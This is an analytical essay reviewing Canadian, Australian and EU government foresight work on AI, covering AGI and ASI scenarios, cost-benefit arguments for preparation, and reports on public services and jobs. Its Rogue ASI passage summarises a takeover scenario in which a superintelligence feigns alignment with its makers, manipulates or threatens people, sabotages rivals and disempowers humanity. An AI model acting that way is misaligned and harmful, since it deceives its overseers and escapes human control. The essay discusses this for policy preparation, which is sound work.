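Skipping AGI is the most questionable cut. The stated reason is that as soon as one AGI exists, its owner can run many copies day and night, much faster than people work, and those copies could do AI research, so ASI would follow quickly. But research also requires experiments, which take chips, electricity and time, and more copies would compete for the same data centres. Some participants said that supply chains, energy and costs would similarly limit the use of ASI itself. If such limits slowed AI research, years could pass between AGI and ASI.

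Even if AGI lasts only a year before ASI, governments might make their most important decisions in that year, such as whether to let development continue and who should control it. The executive summary recommends that governments prepare for both AGI and ASI, but a finance or labour ministry will find no scenario in which AI can do any office job while people still understand and direct it.

Dropping uncontrollable AI below the level of AGI also leaves a gap, because it excludes roughly the case the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat raised in 2023, when it warned of relying on a "brittle and fragile yet widely-deployed technology". The second scenario partly covers this case by including AI agents that are not fully reliable, and Policy Horizons Canada covered more of it in its story of careless landlords and insurers.

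### Two futures without AGI

In **AI Stall**, AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, and nobody expects AGI to be possible before 2050. Companies in most countries catch up with the leaders, prices fall, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection can afford a capable assistant. Systems become more reliable, so people use them for more things. Many workers lose their jobs, but growth brings in enough tax revenue to retrain and support them. The security risks come from misuse. AI helps cyberattackers and bioterrorists more than it helps those defending against them, and cheap autonomous weapons force armies to re-equip. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend spreading AI widely, helping displaced workers, strengthening cyber and biological defences, and tightening the rules on autonomous weapons.

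The participants who discussed this future were more worried about jobs. They thought unemployment would probably lead to unrest just as AI was making lone attackers more dangerous. They also worried about foreign interference through private AI companies, and about entire sectors depending on one system. One participant said adoption alone "will entirely change the national security landscape".

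In **Precarious Precipice**, AI is more capable. Agents complete tasks that would take an expert hours or days in fields such as programming, and millions of humanoid robots work in factories and other workplaces. These systems lack only a few of the abilities needed for AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A sudden advance might, for example, let one country find another's mobile nuclear missiles, which would undermine deterrence.

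The main dilemma is how much AI to adopt. A country that adopts too little falls behind economically and militarily, while one that adopts too much becomes vulnerable to unforeseen failures and may drift into what the paper calls gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer matter much to the economy or to government. This could happen even if every system did what its user wanted. No country can easily settle on a sensible middle level alone, because it would lose ground to rivals that adopted more. The paper therefore suggests international limits on adoption if necessary, along with common reliability standards and the means to slow or pause work on AGI. It adds that a ban on AGI could make this future safer while keeping it very prosperous, though governments would find the ban hard to maintain.

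Participants described AGI in this scenario as "always one innovation away". They were more concerned than the authors about everyday life, including the possibility that young people would get nearly all their information from AI and that skills would disappear once nobody practised them by hand. Their proposals included licences for developing AI, archives to preserve knowledge, and an incident-reporting system like the one used in aviation.

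### Three futures with superintelligence

The other scenarios start with AI that automates AI research, reaches AGI and soon becomes ASI. Within a few years its cognitive capacity exceeds that of all humanity. In two of these scenarios people can control it, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unrealistic by 2030. They included such control because some companies and policy makers are aiming for it, and to show that other serious dangers would remain even if the control problem were solved.

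In **Hypercompetition**, several developers have controllable ASI. In one version, five companies (two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere) each own an ASI and can dictate to governments and their armies. In the other, the American and Chinese governments have each merged their own country's developers and control one ASI. The rivals might settle into a stable balance, but a miscalculation could also lead to war, especially early on. The recommendations are agreements between the rivals, better corporate governance, and democratic state control of AI companies before any of them creates ASI.

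That last recommendation is awkward because nationalisation by rival governments also leads to the second version of the scenario. It may reduce the danger from an unaccountable chief executive but increase the danger of an arms race. Participants saw part of this problem and suggested agreeing in advance on how any nationalisation would work. Those who discussed the two rival states compared the situation to the Cold War and said that export controls would be necessary but could worsen tensions.

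In **Hyperpower**, one company or government builds ASI first and uses it to hold everyone else back. A small group could then impose its values on the world permanently. To prevent this, the authors propose stronger checks within companies and governments, and support for whichever developer is most likely to resist a takeover by one faction. They doubt that even an established democracy's constitution would be enough if the same people controlled both the ASI and the army. They suggest putting the system under an international body whose members include rival military powers, so that each could retaliate if another tried to seize it.

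Participants discussed an American and a Chinese version separately. In the American version, they named nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. They thought even a mistaken belief that somebody had ASI could trigger this. Some called the Chinese version "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group found no benefits in it. Several expected shared values to protect Canada if the United States had the ASI. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with the United States. This is a weak plan for a national security community, and it does not address the authors' worry, which applies to any sole owner of ASI.

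In the **Rogue ASI** scenario, reckless companies outpace careful ones and create an ASI that nobody can control. The ASI has its own goals but pretends to share its makers' goals while it still needs them. It gets people to act for it by hiring, persuading or threatening them, sabotages possible competitors, and builds factories that can build more factories. Once it no longer depends on people, it kills or disempowers them. The scenario relies on contested assumptions, above all that an ASI would be very unlikely to respect human interests unless it were deliberately designed to. Someone who rejects that assumption can still ask what a government should do if it turned out to be true.

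The paper puts prevention first, through binding agreement between at least the leading AI powers, on the view that it would probably be too late to act once an artificial superintelligence (ASI) existed. As a last resort, it proposes plans to isolate or destroy the data centre where the ASI runs, and to shut down the internet if the ASI gets out. Participants pointed out that drastic measures could be catastrophic. An electromagnetic pulse that destroyed the world's electronics, for instance, would cause mass starvation. Participants also suggested paper-based backup systems, stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and negotiating with the ASI.

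### "No regrets" and "necessary bets"

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into two lists. "No regrets" actions would help in most or all of the scenarios, and include better cyber defence, early detection of new diseases, protection for whistleblowers, support for displaced workers and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. Each "necessary bet" is mainly useful in one scenario. Examples are limits on AI adoption, for the Precarious Precipice scenario, and the ability to stop anyone from building ASI, for the Rogue ASI scenario.

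Governments would normally carry out the first list and keep the second in reserve. The authors think it may be necessary to start on both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly, and they describe the costs as relatively modest. They do not estimate those costs, however, and some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall they would remove regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they would set international limits on it. A government could remove a privacy rule while negotiating limits on automation, but it would have to decide which AI uses to encourage and which to restrict. The authors partly address this by proposing that governments promote only reliable systems and keep AI out of areas such as nuclear launch decisions.

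The source of the boldest recommendation is also unclear. The executive summary lists, among the proposals "raised by the workshop participants", stopping everyone in the world from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The appendix records support for licences, inspections and international agreements to avoid a rogue ASI, but not for this rule. A participant may have proposed it and the summary of the discussion may have omitted it. Without better evidence, it is safer to treat the proposal as the paper's own.

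Participants ended the day with more modest suggestions, including an "AI mission office" within government and international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed responses when a system crosses a threshold. One participant thought the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI. That view supports spreading control widely, but having more developers also raises the chance that a reckless one will build an uncontrollable system, as happens at the start of the Rogue ASI scenario.

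### The five percent argument

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were only five percent, it would be irresponsible for governments to ignore the possibility or to have no plans for it. The five percent is a hypothetical low figure and not their estimate. The argument appears in the authors' main text and not in the record of the discussion. Spelled out in full, it has six premises:

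1. The chance that somebody develops AGI or ASI within five years is at least five percent.
2. If that happens, the harm could be enormous, up to human extinction.
3. Preparing in advance would make that harm less likely or less severe.
4. A government that waits for clear signs will probably have too little time to prepare.
5. The preparations cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent.
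6. Governments have a duty to take precautions that are worth their cost.

The authors offer the most support for the claim about probability. They cite rapid progress, heavy investment, and predictions by companies, forecasters and independent experts, while warning that companies have reasons to exaggerate. According to the announcement of Cass-Beggs's talk *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, most informed estimates are that AI capable of posing an extinction risk could become possible in two to ten years. If those estimates are even roughly right, a five percent probability within five years is low.

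Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics whom Policy Horizons Canada consulted, object to this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion, although that too would be an existential risk. The comparison is a good argument against assigning a probability to a disaster merely because it is imaginable. It is weaker against AGI, because large companies are openly trying to build it and their systems keep improving, while there is no sign of an alien invasion. The objection is stronger against estimates of what happens after AGI arrives, because there is no comparable record to learn from.

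Five percent is also well within the range that governments already plan for. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts risks by likelihood and impact, usually over five years. It gives a catastrophic pandemic a 5–25% chance. Only one other of the register's 95 risks, a failure of the water supply, has the same combination of likelihood and impact. The UK treats AI as a chronic risk and assesses it separately, so AGI has no rating on this scale.

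But the five percent is the chance that AGI or ASI arrives, not the chance of a catastrophe. If one arrival in ten ended in catastrophe, that chance would be 5% × 10% = 0.5%, in the UK's second-lowest likelihood band (0.2–1%). Governments do prepare for unlikely disasters, including a national power outage, but this comparison makes AGI look less exceptional.

A rough calculation shows what a government could justify spending. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, bases his own estimates on the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use for the value of a life. For Canada's roughly 40 million people, that comes to $400 trillion. The benefit of preparing is this sum multiplied by the chance that AGI or ASI arrives, the chance that it then kills everyone, and the share of that danger that preparation removes. Apart from the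 five percent, the probabilities and shares below are only for illustration:

| | Low guesses | Higher guesses |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or ASI arrives within five years | 5% | 5% |
| It then kills everyone | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the danger that preparation removes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Expected benefit for Canada** | **$20 million** | **$2 billion** |

Even $20 million would pay for a small team for five years. With the higher guesses, Canada could break even while spending $400 million a year, more than a hundred times the reported annual budget of Policy Horizons Canada. Both results leave out deaths abroad, future generations, and wars or tyrannies that don't cause extinction.

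The results differ a hundredfold even though the five percent is the same in both. They therefore depend heavily on how well preparation works, which the paper hardly discusses. Canada has little power over the American and Chinese companies most likely to build AGI, so its own efforts might remove only a tiny part of the danger unless they help bring about an international agreement. Some preparations could also do harm. For example, a plan to sabotage a rival's data centres might start the war that participants feared.

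Jones arrives at much larger sums. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average economic output per head. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but the virus was already killing people, and officials had a better idea of which measures would help. His larger figures, too, depend on how effective the spending would be.

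### Other disasters with the same claim

Governments face many unlikely disasters, and someone could make a five percent argument for each. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this is a serious problem even when every probability and cost is known. In its simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen in the future unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption, the goods and services people use. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Taken separately, each is worth averting, because society would give up as much as 40% to avoid it.

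Yet society should avert only one of them. Once people have given up 35% of their consumption, further sacrifices hurt more, so averting the second disaster is worth only 33% of what they have left but still costs 35%. Averting neither disaster scores −5 on the economists' scale of welfare, where a number closer to zero is better, while averting both scores −4.73 and averting just one scores −4.62. A government that approved every project that passed its own cost-benefit test would therefore leave people worse off than one that compared the projects.

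The best reply depends on the size of the projects. Martin and Pindyck find that the ordinary rule of doing any project whose benefits exceed its costs still works when projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. Emergency plans, exercises and a team that monitors AI capabilities are small enough that a government can afford them for AGI and several other dangers, although senior officials' attention is harder to expand than a budget.

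Many preparations help with more than one disaster. The UK government plans for consequences that different risks share, such as the loss of essential services. At the Ottawa workshop, one participant compared such preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people pushing prams or making deliveries. Backup systems that work without the internet would be useful after a cyberattack or a long power cut even if nobody ever built ASI.

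This reply does not apply to the most expensive bets. The ability to stop ASI development anywhere in the world would help little in a flood or a pandemic, and enforcing a ban could mean giving up large economic benefits. A government considering a ban would need to estimate what it would cost, how well it would work and what else the same effort could achieve.

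## Australia: the Long-term Insights Briefing on AI and CSIRO's long-range outlooks

Australia's first Long-term Insights Briefing examined how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services, a much narrower question than the Ottawa workshop's. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) started this pilot in June 2023 and published the results that October, after the Secretaries Board had endorsed the topic. By then CSIRO, the national science agency, had published two long-range outlooks that dealt with AI, one of which described far more capable machines than the briefing did.

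### Why the first briefing was about trust

PM&C's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* gives two main reasons for its choice of topic. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, had started a public debate about the role of AI in Australian society. AI might also greatly improve public services, but agencies that introduced it badly could lose the public's trust and, with it, the benefits.

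Australians had in mind the recent Robodebt scheme, in which the government had used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, a month into the pilot. PM&C pointed out that the calculations did not involve AI, but expected most people to ignore that distinction when judging the government's use of new technology.

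The department distinguishes trust, an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, which depends on how an organisation behaves. It breaks trustworthiness down into integrity, competence, performance and empathy. This framework is useful for an agency that wants to know how to introduce a chatbot, but it focuses on the agency's conduct and gives little reason to ask how capable the AI might become.

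Ninety-one people took part in focus groups and workshops, 135 responded to a public consultation and 5,039 answered a survey. PM&C concentrated on organisations that represent women or support people in hardship, because earlier surveys had found more distrust of public services among women, First Nations people, people with disability, the unemployed and people outside the cities. The experts came from universities, government agencies and companies such as IBM and Amazon Web Services.

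Community representatives were happy for AI to be a "sidekick" that shortens waiting times and simplifies paperwork. They wanted a person to oversee its decisions, and some thought AI could not understand what people want or feel. The experts were more concerned about outdated laws and a shortage of skills. They also expected fraud to increase as it became harder to tell people from machines, and thought public services would always need human support staff.

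In the survey, 42% of respondents trusted the government to use AI responsibly to make services faster. Personalised advice was the least popular use, with 34% distrusting the government to provide it. Trust in the government to use AI for faster services was 70% among people who said they knew AI "very well" and 37% among those with slight knowledge. PM&C took this to suggest that trust would grow as people became familiar with AI, but the survey is weak evidence for that because it compares different people at one point in time. People who already like technology may learn more about it, and younger respondents reported both more knowledge and more trust.

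### Four deliberate caricatures

The team then wrote four scenarios with help from the Futures Hub at the Australian National University's National Security College. PM&C's *Summary of insights from the stakeholder engagement and future scenarios workshops* describes them as "caricatures" meant to provoke a reaction rather than to show likely futures. At least two mixed groups of community representatives, AI experts and officials discussed each scenario.

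In *High personalisation and intervention*, the government's public consultation takes five years instead of the promised two. By 2031 Australia is about five years behind other developed countries, but it has a system called ServMe that provides every government service in one place. Citizens who choose the top tier get a digital twin, which monitors their bank transactions, heart rate, sleep and mood, and claims benefits they didn't know about. They can leave at any time, but the AI cannot unlearn what it has learned from their data. Participants saw the appeal of telling their story to the government only once, but noted that a failure in ServMe could affect every service.

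*Climate's influence on the system* is set in 2033, when fires, droughts and cyclones keep most public servants busy. AI handles passports, tax returns and unemployment benefits from start to finish, and people identify themselves by voice, face or breath. Anyone who wants to see a human has to apply for an appointment and wait behind disaster victims, the acutely ill and victims of crime. Participants agreed that people in crisis should come first, but objected to slower service for others who preferred to deal with a person.

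*AI making public services healthy* describes a future in which, by 2031, watches, clothes, beds and car seats check their owners for signs of illness. The data suggest that within a decade illness in the cities will halve and public health spending will fall by 60%. Remote areas lack the necessary infrastructure, so the government plans to predict their needs from data about city patients. Commentators want people who withhold their data to pay more for care. Participants considered it coercive to make good service depend on accepting the technology. They feared that First Nations communities, where trust was already low, would withdraw further.

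The last scenario, *Public Private Partnerships*, takes place in 2028. Government has fallen behind industry and turns to companies for access to leading AI models from the United States, Japan and the EU. Firms such as GoogelSoft offer excellent service to people who buy their devices and let them collect nearly all their data, while people who share less get more basic service. Participants did not trust the companies to use the data only for the stated purposes. They wanted government to develop the models itself, or at least to hold companies to its own standards.

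PM&C drew four insights from the project: agencies must design and use AI with integrity, they should not sacrifice empathy to it, AI should improve the performance of services, and people will need long-term support to use it. The first three are close to the attributes that define trustworthiness at the start of the briefing, so the scenarios contributed more to the details than to the main conclusions. On the fourth, PM&C reports that community representatives expected a growing share of people to avoid dealing with government altogether, whereas the experts expected only a few to do so.

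### The level of AI in the briefing

The briefing's scenarios cover general-purpose AI and simpler automated systems, but not AGI. The most capable AI in them is the digital twin, which "acts and thinks like you", but its job is to find services and fill in forms. All four scenarios deliberately include possible bias, private companies and heavy use of personal data. They differ in who holds the data and what happens to people who refuse to share it, but hardly in how capable the AI is. PM&C mentions controllability only in a list of general risks, noting that complex systems might have unintended effects "at scale that are hard to control".

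PM&C explains that AI was changing too quickly for it to predict the technology's potential, so it looked instead at what would influence the public service's use of AI over five to ten years. This is a poor reason for leaving capability out of the scenarios, because a scenario is not a prediction. PM&C asked how Australians would feel about identifying themselves by their breath in 2033 without predicting that they would do so. It could have treated AI capability the same way, as a critical uncertainty.

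Considering AI that can do most office work could have changed the advice. PM&C expects people over 65 to make up 19% of the population in 2032–33, up from 17% a decade earlier, and 23% by 2062–63, so it expects a shortage of workers to push employers to automate. With such AI, the shortage might become a surplus. Agencies would then need fewer staff while more people applied for unemployment benefits, and the government might collect less income tax to pay for them. The scenario about private companies would also change, because the government would depend on foreign firms for most of its administrative judgement as well as its software.

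### CSIRO's four futures for work

CSIRO had considered a surplus of this kind seven years earlier. In 2015 the Department of Employment, the Australian Computer Society and ANZ Bank paid for a study of Australian jobs in 2035, and Boston Consulting Group contributed staff and expertise. According to *Future of work in 2035* (2024), a case study by the non-profit School of International Futures, the project team reviewed existing research, interviewed experts and scored every type of Australian job for its vulnerability to digital technology. About 70 people then helped revise the study's scenarios at a workshop.

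*Tomorrow's Digitally Enabled Workforce* (Hajkowicz, Reeson and colleagues, 2016) begins with six megatrends. The first takes its name from a story in which the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. A kingdom can supply the 2³² − 1 grains (about 4.3 billion) on the first 32 squares, but not the grains on the other 32, which hold 2³² times as many. Hajkowicz and colleagues suggest that digital technology might enter the second half of the board after about 2020.

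The story explains well why people underestimate repeated doubling, but the growth figures behind it are for computing speed, connected devices and data volumes. None of these measures what a machine can do, and a computer that is twice as fast cannot necessarily do twice as many jobs.

For the scenarios, the team chose the two uncertainties that it thought mattered most and were hardest to predict. One was how many tasks machines would take over, and the other was how much institutions would change, including employers, laws and social norms. The team left population ageing off the axes because forecasts of it had proved reliable. The scenarios are named after bodies of water, with depth standing for automation and currents for institutional change:

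| | Employers and jobs are organised much as in 2015 | Freelance and flexible work is common |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines take over far more tasks** | *Harbours*: productivity rises, but many displaced workers struggle to find new careers | *Oceans*: government helps people retrain, and new industries create more jobs than technology destroys |
| **Machines take over somewhat more tasks** | *Lakes*: change is gradual, and Australia may fall behind other countries | *Rivers*: Australians compete for work with freelancers around the world |

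At the top of the automation axis, machines perform "the vast majority of human tasks" better, faster, more safely and more cheaply than people. The scenarios do not use the term AGI, but this description would satisfy a loose definition of it. It goes beyond the usual definition by including physical work.

The stories about individual workers are much less dramatic. In *Harbours*, Sally is still a truck driver. Software does most of the driving, but the public does not accept driverless trucks in built-up areas, so she boards at the edge of the city to watch for hazards and deal with customers. In *Oceans*, Jill has lost her job at a mine and retrained as a landscaper. A portable device suggests plants and layouts for each garden, and robotic arms help her lay tiles.

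Public opinion is a plausible reason for Sally to keep her job. Hajkowicz and colleagues do not explain why Jill's customers still need her if machines are better and cheaper at nearly everything. The customers might prefer to deal with a person, or landscaping might be one of the few tasks that machines still do badly. The scenario describes near-total automation, yet its characters' work has changed only about as much as bank clerks' work did after cash machines arrived.

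Their optimism has some historical support. Between 1995 and 2005, the number of bank tellers in Australia fell by 50,000, while the number of finance professionals rose by a similar amount. Automation had made banks more productive, and they could sell a wider range of services. But finance jobs grew because people were still better than machines at selling and explaining those services. This precedent becomes a weaker guide to the future as machines take over more tasks.

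The study, written well before today's language models, estimates that 44% of Australian jobs were at high risk of automation. It suggests that medical diagnosis and legal writing would probably resist automation "for decades to come", though language models now do a good deal of both. But Hajkowicz and colleagues immediately warned readers to expect surprises, since economists had used driving as an example of work that was hard to automate, only a few years before Google demonstrated a driverless car. They also raised the possibility that empathetic AI would replace many service workers, which PM&C did not do in 2023.

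Despite its age, the study has an advantage over both the briefing and the Canadian scenarios of 2026, because one of its two axes is about what machines can do. An employment department could use the study to check whether a retraining programme would still work if automation went much further than expected.

### The outlook to 2042

CSIRO used a different method for its next big outlook, *Our Future World* (2022). Researchers collected trends from published sources and interviews, kept those with strong evidence, and grouped them into seven megatrends. One of these, "Increasingly autonomous", is mainly about AI. CSIRO published the outlook in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT launched.

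The chapter presents AI as a fast-growing and useful technology. AI's share of scientific publications rose from 0.8% in 2000 to 3.8% in 2019. An Australian company had developed drones that could spot 93% of sharks in the surf, compared with 16% for a human observer. CSIRO also covers deepfakes, public distrust and the ethics of AI, and notes that businesses and governments would probably be slow to use new breakthroughs.

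In its passage on science, CSIRO introduces the Nobel Turing Challenge, an effort to build AI whose discoveries nobody could distinguish from those of the best human scientists. The next sentence states that AI "will augment, not replace" human scientists. CSIRO does not explain why a system as good as the best scientists would only assist them. That might be true if laboratories and funding were the main limits on research, but a reader planning for 2042 would want to see the argument.

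CSIRO's view of the pace of progress is also one-sided. It relays three possible paths for the 2020s from earlier research: growth in AI continues, levels off or gives way to another "winter", when investment and discovery slow sharply. None of the paths has progress speeding up, though CSIRO remarks separately that quantum computing might one day transform the field. The paths also cover only the first of the outlook's two decades.

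CSIRO's method partly explains this. It uses megatrends to understand probable changes, so its researchers look for developments that are already supported by evidence. AGI had no such evidence in 2022, and a careful team using this method would probably have excluded it. A government that wants to prepare for less likely but more serious developments also needs scenarios. CSIRO acknowledges that megatrends need regular updates, but it publishes the full outlook only once a decade, so the next would be due around 2032.

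### The 2028 prototypes

The NSC Futures Hub, which helped PM&C with its scenarios, returned to the subject in April 2025 with AI CoLab, a group that runs events on AI in public services. Their *AI and the Future of the Public Service* (2025) describes a workshop for public servants, academics and business people, some skilled users of AI and others novices or sceptics. Officials took part, but it was a university exercise, not a government one. The organisers call the results ambitious, "even utopian", and ask readers not to treat them as recommendations.

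Participants imagined that a series of scandals had destroyed confidence in public services, and that successful digital entrepreneurs had 24 months to rebuild them around generative AI. They listed the tasks public services perform, looked for ways to use AI in each, and chose the two or three uses that could bring the most change. Each team developed one of these into a prototype and considered how outsiders might react.

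The first of the three published prototypes is a disaster payment that often arrives before people apply for it. The system checks government records against the eligibility rules, pays people in simple cases and asks the others to confirm their details with one press of a button. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, was already using automation in a similar way in 2023, when software could help approve a claim but only staff could refuse one. The main obstacle may be the data, because the prototype depends on combining records from across government, and participants in PM&C's workshops were very worried about the use of personal data even during a crisis. The prototype's designers promise strong privacy protection, but this could be hard to provide.

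The second prototype is a dashboard that shows ministers whether policies are achieving their aims and where progress has stalled. People still set the priorities. In the third, state and federal governments are no longer separate. Teams that work across the old boundaries collect information about what people need, test solutions on a small scale and get funding to expand the ones that work.

The participants imagined Australia without its states by 2028, but none of their prototypes includes AI that is as capable as a person at most intellectual work. This fits their main conclusion that the most serious obstacles lie in the structure, incentives and culture of government, not in the technology. They warned that without changes to these, governments could be writing similar reports in five years.

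### Australian scenarios and AGI

AGI does not appear by name in PM&C's four scenarios, CSIRO's four futures for work, the AI chapter of CSIRO's 2022 outlook or the university prototypes. Only the 2016 study describes machines that would come close to it. All of these are civilian works about jobs, services or broad trends. They do not show whether Australia's defence and intelligence agencies, or its AI safety specialists, have considered AGI in other documents, published or secret.

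The public learned of the 2023 warning from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat only because an inquiry released it. The secretariat had consulted its Five Eyes partners, including Australia, so Australian officials may well have discussed the same risks at the time.

The later Long-term Insights reports cover other subjects. Work on the second, about human services, began in February 2024, and the Secretaries Board endorsed it in May 2026. More than 8,500 Australians contributed, according to PM&C's *New report helps plan for the long-term wellbeing of Australians*. Its insight on technology, in PM&C's *The future of human services*, presents AI as a source of "substantial productivity gains" and better services if agencies understand its limits and manage the risks. The next report will be about work and caring, according to PM&C's *Secretaries Board communique* (2026). AGI could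 profoundly affect both, since it might leave people with more time to care for their relatives and less paid work to live on while they do so.

Australia has the expertise to write a scenario about AGI. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO's digital arm, Data61, represented the country on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, an independent review of the evidence on advanced AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* (DISR, 2025) also lists several Australian organisations that contributed, including the Gradient Institute, which took part in PM&C's pilot. The handbook of foresight methods from APS Reform (2024), the government's programme for improving the public service, includes scenarios among its core techniques.

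Working conditions in the public service may be a bigger obstacle. In May 2026 the Australia and New Zealand School of Government brought together officials and academics who work on long-term policy. ANZSOG's *Building Long-term Public Sector Capability for Future Policy Challenges* (2026) records their view that senior officials, who often change jobs every two or three years, focus on what they can achieve in that time. Several participants had built foresight teams that did good work and then lost their funding. They also warned that people who confuse foresight with prediction end up with lists of risks and little strategic insight. The discussion was not about AGI, but these pressures especially threaten work on a speculative subject that no single department is responsible for.

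There is a reasonable case for starting with services, and participants in the Australian projects emphasised it. One participant in PM&C's workshops thought the key question was "what do I want my government service to be?", whatever AI made possible. A better understanding of AGI would not have prevented Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal. The government takes a similarly practical view in DISR's *Australian Government response* (2026), its reply to a Senate inquiry, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

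The comparison with electricity works for AI that people use as a tool, but it would not fit AI that could do the work of the people using it. A government that plans only for AI as a tool has no way of noticing when its plans stop making sense. Present harms can take priority and receive most of the effort, but that is no reason to ignore AGI, particularly when adding one scenario takes so little work.

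The pilot took about five months, while the report on human services took more than two years, so a second briefing on AI could be quick. PM&C could keep the disaster payments, health monitors and private contractors from its existing scenarios and add CSIRO's automation axis from 2016. Participants would discuss each service twice, first with AI that assists staff and then with AI that does their work better than they can.

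## The EU institutions' trend reports: ESPAS and the Commission's Strategic Foresight Report

In April 2024, nine EU institutions and bodies published a joint report that mentions, in one sentence, the risk of AI "taking over" and causing catastrophes. Neither Policy Horizons Canada nor Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet presents that as a risk in its main reports on AI. In September 2025, the European Commission named superintelligence in a single sentence of its own report. Both EU reports cover subjects from ageing to the oceans, so their brevity on AI is understandable. It is a more serious fault that the warnings have little effect on the rest of the analysis.

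### How nine institutions write one report

*Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024) is the joint report from ESPAS, the network that prepares the EU's shared outlook on global trends. It lists the network's members as the European Parliament, the General Secretariat of the Council, the Commission, the EU's diplomatic service, the European Economic and Social Committee, the Committee of the Regions, the Court of Auditors, the European Investment Bank and the EU Institute for Security Studies. ESPAS publishes a report before each five-year political cycle, and this was the fourth.

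Six people wrote the final text, with support from a core team of ten more and guidance from a steering group. The institutions chose ten topics together. The writers then drew on published research, the network's annual conferences and discussions across the nine bodies. Each chapter describes current trends, lists the main uncertainties up to 2040 and considers what they could mean for the EU. Short boxes present early signs of change from the network's horizon scanning.

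Like most foresight reports, this one does not bind the institutions behind it, and it offers no policy prescriptions. This lets auditors, diplomats and bankers agree on a description of the world without agreeing on what to do about it. It probably also favours points that most of them already accept, and limits the more contested ones to a brief, cautious mention.

### AI in *Global Trends to 2040*

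Noonan and colleagues discuss AI mostly in the chapter on technology. They expect it to raise productivity and help the green transition, and suggest that combining it with quantum computing could revolutionise science. They also say more data would speed up the development of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. "Towards 2040", they write, generative AI "could be a peer in human collaboration".

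They list dangers including misuse, the loss of a shared sense of what is true, and, in the extreme case, AI taking over. They also expect private companies to own technologies that society will depend on as much as roads or power lines. Their boldest claim is that the spread of generative AI "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded", because of its possible effects on education, the economy and the welfare state.

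The word "peer" could mean a colleague or an equal in ability. A box on "digital co-workers" supports the first, milder reading. It describes AI teammates that help a group coordinate, share knowledge and make decisions, and it cites early research in which people found it more motivating to work with a human. An AI that equalled its colleagues at most of their work would come close to AGI, and would concern finance and labour ministries as well as office managers.

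The chapter's final part, on what this could mean for the EU, is about competitiveness. Europe led in two of ten key technologies, next-generation materials and clean technology. In applied AI it scored 0.4 on a scale where 1 means level with the leading rival. American companies received more than 60% of the funding for "deep tech", companies built on new science and engineering, and European companies 14%. These facts are useful for research policy, but this part does not return to AI taking over or to the disruption of the welfare state. The strategic choice in the executive summary that comes closest to those topics is a question about how EU rules can encourage innovation "while safeguarding against potential harm".

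### Is 2040 too late?

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank then called ICFG, responded just after the European elections of June 2024 with *Future-Proofing Europe*, a largely favourable commentary that quotes with approval the passages on disruption and on AI taking over. The think tank nevertheless argued that ESPAS had underestimated AI, because AI might become a "peer" well before 2040, depending on what the word means, and because generative AI is only one part of general-purpose AI, which was developing quickly.

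The argument about timing rightly starts from the definition of a peer. If a peer is a helpful teammate, 2040 was far too late a date, because people were already using chatbots to draft documents and write software in 2024. If a peer is an equal, the date was open to dispute. ICFG gave no date of its own, but it pointed to early signs of several abilities, including persuasion, long-term planning and autonomous decision-making, and expected them to improve. That is a reason to consider a date earlier than 2040, but not to be confident in one.

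ICFG's argument about categories is slightly wrong as stated. A system that only makes pictures is generative but not general-purpose, so the two groups overlap and neither contains the other. The underlying point is still good. Someone who thinks of AI as a producer of content will worry about deepfakes, copyright and cheating in exams, but a system that makes and carries out plans raises other problems, such as who is liable for what it does and whether anyone can stop it.

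ESPAS could reply that its report maps broad trends and strategic choices, and that readers should not expect it to track one technology closely. Noonan and colleagues state that they did not intend a deep or complete analysis of any trend. They also have a good reason for covering so much, because experts had become better at studying wars and financial crises before 2020, but the next great shock came from a virus. A report that concentrated on AI might miss the next surprise in the same way. ESPAS could add that a sentence worded with "could" and "towards 2040" is not a forecast, so an earlier arrival would not prove it wrong.

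This is a fair answer to the complaint that the report lacks detail, but not to the complaint about timing, because timing changes the strategic choices. ESPAS wrote for EU leaders whose terms run until 2029. If AI becomes people's equal around 2040, those leaders can fund some research and leave the hard decisions to their successors, but if it might happen by 2030, they have to prepare for it themselves. The only date the report gives for AI of this kind is the last year it covers. It could have stayed broad and still addressed timing in a sentence, for example by saying that estimates range from a few years to several decades.

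The reply is also weak given the report's aim, which was to examine how trends interact. Its ten trends include a shrinking workforce and accelerating technology. An AI that could do most office work would change how a shrinking workforce affects pensions, taxes and migration.

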